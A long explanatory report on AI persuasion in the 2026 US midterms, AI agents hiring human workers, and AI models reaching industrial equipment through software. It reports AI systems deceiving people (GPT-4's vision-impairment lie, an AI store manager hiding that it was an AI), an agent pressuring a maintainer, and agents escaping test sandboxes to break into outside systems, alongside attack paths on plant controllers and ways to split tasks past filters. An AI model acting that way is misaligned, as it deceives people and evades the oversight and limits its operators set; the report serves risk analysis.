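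By the midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns themselves were using AI in their adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, finds AI adverts by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for telltale visuals. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By the last weekend of the campaign there were close to 300, and spending had passed $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.

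KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. A voter in Dallas told KPBS that he remembered thinking the AI adverts he saw were clearly fake, but not what was in them.

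The results do not establish that the adverts had no effect. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the adverts. The count also over-represents clumsy adverts, because trackers are most likely to miss those with no disclaimer and no visible flaws. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI adverts to be as good as any other by 2028. These elections were also hardly a test of the kind of persuasion that did so well in the trials, which relied on conversation.

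Foreign operations posted a lot but mostly reached their own circles. CNA describes three China-linked groups of accounts on X that, according to the analysis firm Graphika, drew most of their attention from within those circles. A long-running Russian operation called Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X, boosted by over 1,000 automated accounts. It targeted Israeli and French politics as well as American politics.

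Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, studied about 274,000 posts on six races and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. In Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the candidates for governor. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026). If that means that posts by fake accounts drew only the other 0.2%, few people saw them despite their number. The figures are second-hand and rest on Cyabra's own methods, but a company that sells monitoring has little reason to understate the reach of bots.

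### The warning about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that things will change. Its 22 authors include Bostrom and two of the researchers who worked on the persuasion trials, Rand and Pennycook. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas.

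The swarm they describe could persuade people without winning arguments. The authors say people judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others around them seem to think, and that this influences them more than evidence does. A few hundred personas that had spent months in a local forum, each with its own history and manner, could make a fringe view look common. Members who believed it would then repeat it to people the personas never met. This is a valid objection to the calculation above, which assumes people change their minds one at a time and tell no one. The agents could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked, far faster than a human team could.

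Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways conditional, and they present some of the best evidence against them. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human staff, limits that AI would remove.

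That explanation seems only partly right. The operations of 2024 to 2026 could produce fluent text in any language at little cost, and most of them still found no audience, which suggests that earlier operations had not failed for lack of good writing. A swarm would have to gain followers slowly while platforms tried to detect it. Perhaps it could, since software can easily run accounts for a long time, but Anthropic's case is the closest anyone has come to observing this, and nobody has shown that it changed opinions. For now, the evidence suggests that AI persuasion has only small effects on the views of whole electorates.

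The warning is more convincing about harms that need only a few people to change their behaviour. Thousands of personas harassing one journalist, each with a different insult, might drive her out of public life without persuading anybody. The Chinese user's reports described human staff running such campaigns, including a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a dissident who was alive. A Voice of America investigation had found such material spreading in 2023.

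### What evidence would settle it

Comparing national opinion before and after a campaign will not reliably detect a shift as small as 0.32 points on the 0–100 scale. If ratings typically vary between people by about 30 points (the standard deviation), a researcher would need roughly 138,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual standard of statistical significance. Knowing everyone's earlier ratings would reduce the number needed, but not to the size of an ordinary poll. A study that finds "no detectable effect" on a whole population could therefore easily have missed a shift of this size.

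It is much easier to compare people who were reached with similar people who were not. In the worked example, those who had the conversation are still 3.2 points from where they started, and about 1,400 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference. A social media company could run the test by hiding the posts of suspected personas from a random selection of users for several months, then surveying both groups. If the swarm hypothesis is right, the gap between the groups should widen over time, and opinions should shift among friends of the exposed users. If the sceptics are right, even heavy exposure should make little difference.

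Only the platforms can do this, and they share little data. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that researchers' reliance on the companies for data was "problematic". An easier sign to watch for is whether AI personas that start with no audience begin to gain real followers on their own. Rybar's personas did not have to, because some of its accounts already had large followings.

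AI persuasion can also do harm that doesn't show up in election results. Ahmed thinks the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, partly because fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented. Schroeder and colleagues add that some people who run fake campaigns may welcome being exposed, because the news also spreads doubt. Both claims are plausible but harder to test than a change in votes.

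### When the chatbot is the source

The larger numbers in the table all come from assistants, and an assistant can influence people even if its maker doesn't intend it to. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The people who read those answers were looking for information and got it from a product they used for other things. This solved the problem for the video's makers that had made most of the operations above fail.

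Others are already trying to reach voters this way, some of them openly. The Standard describes a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks what language models say about candidates and suggests how to influence it. It also describes similar research on the right. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant mainly for the programs that collect training data for AI models.

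Unlike rival campaigns, a slant that every major assistant picked up from the same polluted sources would push everyone the same way. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a crowd can judge better than an expert only if its members judge independently. They are writing about swarms, but the point applies just as well to millions of people who take advice on money, health and voting from one model. If each person asked a different friend instead, many of the errors would cancel out.

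Flattery would produce yet another pattern. Suppose half of a country's people rate a policy at 60 and half at 40, and they all use an assistant that tends to agree with them. If each person moves 4 points further in the direction they already leaned, the two halves end up at 64 and 36. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 28, but the average stays at 50, so a survey that tracked only the average would show no effect.

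Attachment to a chatbot could affect far fewer people but harm each of them much more. Criminals already exploit it in scams, which can succeed even if chatbots have weak effects on the average person, because they need only a few victims. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. Paid adverts led them to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what sort of woman they wanted and passed them on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT, together with automated replies, built trust and then pressed for increasingly large payments. The scammers' own records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

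### Checks on manipulation

The most active checks come from the AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all stepped up their monitoring before the midterms, and OpenAI kept a team of more than a dozen people working in shifts. Banning accounts makes an operator's work harder, but it does little to stop operators who can run a model themselves, as the campaign against Takaichi showed. According to UA.News, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice found that popular chatbots generally refuse to endorse election conspiracy theories but regularly produce text, images and video that could be used to spread doubt about the vote. About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, according to KPBS, though not all of them require a disclaimer. These laws apply to a video of a candidate but would not clearly cover a private conversation.

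Google DeepMind has gone further than banning particular uses by making manipulation one of the dangers it tests for. The third version of its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a "critical capability level" for manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

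Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests that resemble the trials in the previous section but use three groups. One group has no contact with AI, another talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and the third talks to a model without those instructions. The tests measure both efficacy, or how well manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily the model resorts to it. The third group is useful because a model that manipulates people when nobody has told it to is a problem of misalignment as well as misuse.

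Google DeepMind called its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" in March 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, beside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The company published that version on 17 April, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

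A test of this kind measures how well a model persuades one person. The calculation at the start of this section depends just as much on how many people the model talks to, which can grow tenfold without changing the test score. A moderately persuasive model with a billion users could shift a population's views more than a highly persuasive model with few users, but a threshold based on ability alone would flag only the second.

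## Can an AI system get physical work done by hiring or instructing people?

An AI system that can pay people does not have to persuade them of anything. Operator could get eggs delivered easily, because the Washington Post columnist's card paid for them and Instacart found the courier. For a less standard job, an agent would need to arrange five things itself: money or an account to spend from, a way to find workers, instructions they can follow, a way to check that they did the work, and a person or company to sign contracts, because software has no legal standing of its own.

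### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case comes from the testing of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The testers, a group called ARC Evals that later became METR, told the model to hire somebody to open an account with 2Captcha. 2Captcha solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. A worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, asked half-jokingly whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human in the physical world".

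ARC Evals' own record of the test, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes far more human help than most retellings do. The testers supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. The worker opened the requested account about 15 minutes after the first messages, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted that idea and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved two, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model returned with the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

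Nobody told the model to lie about being a robot, although the false name may have encouraged it to. The case is therefore fair evidence that a 2023 model could write a usable job description and mislead a worker who asked an awkward question. It is little evidence of whether the model could have obtained the money or the account, or come up with the plan, by itself, and the job involved no physical work.

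### AI-run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent on a longer job. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and emailed for help when the shelves needed filling. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler without telling the model. The model's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment, so the project did not test whether the model could find workers itself.

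The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It was also unreliable with its helpers. It invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and threatened to find another labour supplier when an actual employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to put on a blue blazer and deliver goods in person.

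The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals. Anthropic gave the agent no means of paying, so that it had to ask a person before every purchase. When a staff member reported shoplifting, the agent offered them a job as a guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone.

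In 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, games, candles and clothing, and let an AI agent called Luna hire its staff. The company gave Luna a $100,000 budget and told it to turn a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. They greet customers and restock shelves, while Luna handles inventory, pricing and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

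Luna's early record as a manager was mixed. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports mistakes in staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, adds that Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna also did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI system when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. This was milder than the TaskRabbit lie, but Luna did it without hints from a tester.

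Andon Labs still backs the shop. Its founders signed the three-year lease, and its staff approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. The two workers are legally Andon Labs' employees, with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). Software manages them day to day, but they know a human employer owes them their wages. Nobody has tested whether they would have taken the job from a program with no company behind it.

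### Websites where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people without going through an employer. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent can search for them, book them and pay from a digital wallet. The number of people who signed up drew a lot of attention. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) measured activity on the site two weeks after its launch.

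| RentAHuman on 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
| Public job listings | 303 |
| Places for workers in those listings | 12,049 |
| Listings marked "completed" | 37 |
| Completed listings that recorded at least one worker | 2 |

There were almost 1,800 registered workers for every listing. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent totals for the places filled, but by either total fewer than 3% were filled. The number of completed listings is also a poor guide to the work done, because whoever posts a job can close it at any time. A requester can also get some work done without the site recording it. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid.

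Most of the requesters were probably people. Only 99 of the 303 listings came through the channels built for software, and people can use those too. Some listings look automated, such as 20 that one account posted, typically 28 seconds apart.

A later count found a larger market that was not much more automated. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, of which requesters had cancelled 531. Removing adverts and other posts that offered no task left 779. The site labelled the requester as an agent or bot in 72 of these and as human in 676. The 72 came from 20 names, and the labels are unverified. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

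In its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company says it now handles real deployments, including data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat, but it doesn't say how many jobs have been completed. Until somebody publishes such a figure, these sites are evidence that many people will register to work for an AI system, but only weak evidence that agents can get much done through them.

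### Which steps people still supply

AI agents are now best at the middle stages of hiring and instructing people, while the beginning and end depend more on humans. Agents can advertise a job, compare applicants, hold an interview and write instructions, though they make errors that an ordinary manager would sometimes make too.

In every case here, a backer supplied the money. An agent could in principle earn or steal money itself, and a digital wallet makes it easier to spend that money without a bank account. Thirteen of the 303 listings in February offered payment in cryptocurrency.

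Checking the work is harder for a program than for a manager who can go and look. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the 779 listings called for a photograph, 27% for a video and 11% for evidence of where the worker had been. Software can collect such reports without anyone reading them. Mehta and Deshkumar describe seven listings in which workers had to phone an organisation and submit the answers to a web address, where a program collected them. But a dishonest worker can easily fake a photograph. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists authenticating workers' evidence without intrusive surveillance as an open problem.

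An AI agent cannot provide a legal signature. This hardly matters for a person who misuses an AI system, since they can sign a lease or register a company themselves. A misaligned system acting against its developer would need a willing front man, a stolen identity or jobs small enough that nobody asks for a contract.

### People already take orders from software

Algorithmic management, in which software assigns and monitors work, was common long before AI agents. A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip, sets the fare, suggests the route and records the customer's rating. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner shows a worker which shelf to go to next and records how long the task takes. Millions of people work whole shifts this way, which shows that many people will take orders from a program.

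Ride-hailing apps and similar programs are a limited guide to whether an AI agent could hire people, because they direct short, familiar tasks that a company has spent years standardising. Workers know which company runs the app, and they can complain to it or sue it. Even so, drivers turn down bad trips and switch between competing apps. An agent that invented an unusual job for strangers would start without standardised tasks or a known company behind it.

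An AI system could instead place an order with a business that already has this structure, as Operator did. For ordinary physical work, this seems much more practical than managing people directly. The company also handles the employment contracts and checks the work, but it usually won't do work outside its normal trade.

### Can AI instructions replace hands-on skill?

Some jobs take practical skill, and an AI agent that can't find a skilled person willing to help would have to talk an untrained person through the work. The best test of whether current chatbots can do this is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. Half could use only the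 internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters for dangerous biology switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, a difference of one person is not meaningful, so the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 people would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed if they also had AI, though the plausible range is 7 to 26.

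The trial shows fairly clearly that mid-2025 models don't turn most novices into competent technicians, but they may still provide useful help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Newer models might help more.

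Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique helps more than reading about it. But these novices had to know what to ask, and 40% of the AI group never sent a model a photograph of their work. An AI agent running the job could require a photograph at every step and correct mistakes before they affected later steps. It is unclear whether this would help much, because in the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more did no better.

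An agent with money could also avoid the problem by hiring someone already trained or sending the work to an automated laboratory. A trained person needs much less instruction but is more likely to understand what the work is for.

### Would workers notice a harmful purpose?

A worker who would refuse to take part in a crime might still do a harmless-looking piece of one. The sites that let agents hire people make this easier, because a worker sees only the description of their own task. One worker could photograph a building while another delivered a parcel to it, and neither would need to know about the other. Workers may also not be told that an agent is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman labelled the requester as human in 300 of 303 listings, including all those that came through its software channels.

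Two historical cases give some support to this worry. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped enrich uranium, and most learned what it was for only when the United States bombed Hiroshima. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. Both said they thought they were taking part in a video prank. In each case, however, experienced people who knew the whole plan directed the work with government backing. Workers at Oak Ridge also had an official reason not to ask questions.

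Dividing a job into more pieces makes each piece look more innocent, but it also brings in more people who might become suspicious. Suppose that 20 workers each have a 5% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that nobody does is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

With 100 workers, each with the same 5% chance of becoming suspicious, the chance that none of them does falls to 0.6%. If dividing the work more finely cuts each worker's chance to 0.5%, that figure rises to 61%. Splitting the work helps the organiser only if it reduces each worker's chance of becoming suspicious by a larger factor than it increases the number of workers. The 5% and 0.5% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

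The chance of noticing would also vary greatly from piece to piece. A courier carrying a sealed box learns almost nothing about the plan. Somebody who handles a dangerous material or enters a guarded site will usually know it, and whoever puts the pieces together sees more of the plan than anyone else. Each handover also adds a chance of failure, and judging by the shops, agents still make many mistakes when coordinating far simpler work. For now, the danger seems greatest for harms that need only a few ordinary errands, especially if a malicious person does the suspicious part themselves.

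### Identity checks, payment rules and supplier screening

Job sites can catch the crudest requests with simple rules. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven, such as flagging any listing that moved the conversation to a private messaging app, and reported that these flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. They had already seen the listings when they wrote the rules, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and they acknowledge that a careful requester could reword a listing to avoid being flagged. A filter that reads one listing at a time can also miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters need to judge such jobs in combination. That is possible when they all come from one account on one site, but much harder when they are spread across several accounts or sites.

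Banks and payment companies generally have to verify their customers' identities, which makes it harder for an AI agent to open accounts on its own. These checks don't stop an agent from using an account that a person opened and handed over, or one that its owner gave it for shopping. The law is also unsettled about who is liable when an agent gives a worker unlawful instructions. Clearer liability would give account holders a reason to watch what their agents buy.

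Spending limits and human approval, like those at Andon Market, protect well against mistakes. They also constrain a misaligned agent as long as all its money is in accounts its owner controls. They don't stop a person who is misusing an agent, because that person would approve the purchases. The people who give approval can also become targets. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had put pressure on a software maintainer.

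Supplier screening can work even when the worker does not know what the job is for, because a courier cannot collect something that the supplier refused to sell. Companies that sell dangerous materials can check both the product and the buyer, and many makers of synthetic DNA compare orders with sequences from known pathogens. Screening is most effective when a harmful project needs an unusual item with few sellers, provided that all of them screen and share information about suspicious orders. It offers almost no protection when the project needs only items sold in any hardware shop.

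## Which existing machines could an AI system reach through software?

An AI system can use a machine that already takes commands from a computer without having to pay or persuade anyone. It needs a way to reach the machine and enough knowledge of the equipment to produce the intended effect.

### How software moves equipment

In a town's water tank, a sensor measures the water level. A controller, which is a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with the operators' target and signals an actuator, a part that turns a signal into motion or force. Here the actuator is a motor that opens or closes a valve. Operators watch the level on a screen and can change the target. Engineers call this arrangement an industrial control system. Power stations, refineries and production lines use much larger versions.

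Dangerous plants usually have a separate safety system as well, with its own sensors, controllers and valves. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 10 bar and the safety system shuts the plant down at 14. If someone altered the main controller to aim for 20 bar, the pressure would rise to 14 and the plant would stop. The owner would lose production, but the vessel would survive. Many plants also have protection that uses no software, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens at 16 bar regardless of what the computers are doing. To do more than shut the plant down, an attacker has to understand all of these layers and how the process reacts when they fail.

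Few intruders get that far. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) quotes Kaspersky researchers who described many recent attempts as "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". The article argues that once attackers reach the machinery, their success depends mostly on whether they understand it well enough to break it.

### Why plants are easier to reach than they should be

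Plant owners try to protect controllers by dividing their networks into zones. Office computers that handle email go in one zone and controllers in another, and firewalls between them let only certain traffic through. The strictest version is an air gap, where nothing connects the control system to any outside network.

Owners keep adding connections to save money. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes operators who check a plant from home and suppliers who log in from another state. This remote access can let two people run a plant that used to need six. Each connection also gives attackers a possible way in. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. In May, federal inspectors reported that more than 70% of the water systems they had visited since September 2023 were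 breaking basic security rules. An internet scan reported in VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* suggests the problem is still common.

### Four attacks on physical equipment

Four well-documented attacks show that code can stop equipment and sometimes break it.

| Attack | Physical result | Time | People and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
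| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Probably wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Years, including preparation | Widely attributed to the US and Israel; detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | At least six months inside the networks | Several people acting at once against three electricity companies |
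| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | Months inside the network | Russian military intelligence; specialist knowledge of grid equipment |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down, with no known lasting damage | Two to three years | A team that the US linked to a Russian state institute; expert knowledge of one make of safety controller |

The security company Symantec estimated that writing Stuxnet's code alone took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. Stuxnet reached the plant it attacked even though the plant had no internet connection.

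CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* calls the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid the first known blackout caused by code, because people had operated the switches remotely in the 2015 attack. CSET says the power was out for several hours, but according to most accounts the outage lasted little more than one hour. In both years, Ukrainian engineers restored power by operating equipment manually.

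Triton caused the least disruption of the four but is in some ways the most worrying, because the attackers had tampered with the safety system. They apparently made an error, and the plant shut down safely. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, uses Triton as an example of how long such attacks take, even for states.

AI could help with some parts of an attack more than others. Current models read manuals and write code quickly. But the layout of a particular plant is often not public, and an attacker may need a similar machine to test what the attack will do. Stuxnet's makers reportedly had centrifuges of the same type as the ones they targeted.

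### What AI models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One imitates a company's office network, and taking it over involves 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, called Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial plant.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model completed the office range in 3 of 10 attempts but failed to complete the plant range. It got stuck on the plant's ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the office range in 6 of 10 attempts and the plant range, which no model had completed before, in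 3 of 10.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts models that anyone can download four to seven months behind the most advanced models. An attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's earlier models and about $46 with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model. In July, Kimi K3, another downloadable model, completed the office range once in 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The developer of a downloadable model cannot withdraw it or ban people who misuse it.

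Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an imitation factory it built in a Virginia laboratory. The factory had hundreds of devices, including controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models met all eight attack goals the company had set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network into the control zone and act there. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

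People had to approve every step in which the models exploited a weakness or caused a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or blocked some actions, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The results are good evidence that the models can find and operate unfamiliar equipment, but much weaker evidence that a model could do lasting damage to a working plant, which takes knowledge that most human intruders lack.

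Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that, in a test by the security company Frenos, three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking simulated water and power systems about 90% of the time. The best downloadable model did so 36% of the time. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so "workable" may overstate how usable the plans were.

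### Why a defended plant is different

AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the office range contains a deliberate route to the goal. This matters because a model on a range can keep trying. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

In a defended plant, a failed attempt may alert someone who shuts the intruder out. Suppose that defences reduce the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 5%, and that staff detect half of the failures and end the attack. The chance that the intruder ever succeeds, even with unlimited attempts, is then

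0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10.

The 5% and one-half figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates for real plants. The calculation also covers only one plant. An attacker who doesn't care which town floods can try another plant after being caught. Hammer writes that most of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems are small and have no IT department.

Tests on harder targets suggest that strong defences still help, though less than they did. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra solved none in the hardest category. OpenAI nevertheless judges in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step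 human guidance. That judgment concerns breaking into computers, and an intruder would still need to know what to do with the machinery.

### Attacks on real plants in 2026

Attackers already use AI against industrial targets. In January 2026, intruders used Claude to look for a route towards the control systems of a Mexican water utility, but there is no evidence that they got into them. In August, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against American industrial controllers. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes that activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

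Other attacks in 2026 did have physical effects. Help Net Security reports that over about six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. An attack also shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The British government told The Irish Times (2026) that the plant was a small generator and the wider energy system was never at risk. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. Attackers can do this much damage without it, and AI could make such attacks more frequent even if it didn't make them more severe.

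### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In those attacks, people chose the targets. During 2026, agents from several developers also entered outside computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents working on a nearly impossible test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks.

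Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its own by September, and CBS News described the last in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. Agents also took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 AISI test runs in late July, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

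The published accounts describe access to data, malicious code and fake identities, but no effect on physical equipment. One incident might have led people to take physical action. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

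The lack of physical effects is only weak evidence that these agents could not have reached machinery, because many of them were trying to complete a computing task and interfering with a pump would not have helped. The incidents are better evidence of what agents are willing to do, since they show that an agent may break into a real organisation's computers without being asked to.

### Vehicles and robots that take remote updates

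Every power plant has its own layout, but a manufacturer may sell thousands of nearly identical cars or robots and update them all with one file. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed hospital care. RAND's warning that one update might put millions of robots under hostile control depends on the same ability to change many machines at once.

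Manufacturers usually protect updates with a digital signature, which a vehicle checks before installing them, so an attacker would have to break into the manufacturer's systems or find a flaw in the vehicle. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek found such a flaw and remotely cut the power to a Jeep's wheels while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Ten years later, Oslo's public transport company tested a Chinese-made electric bus and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop it remotely.

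An attack that stopped robotaxis would not depend on how reliably they drive, because stopping a vehicle takes much less skill than driving it. Such an attack could paralyse a city's traffic for a day. Using the vehicles for anything more complicated would take longer, giving owners time to notice and disconnect them or stop charging them.

### Military drones

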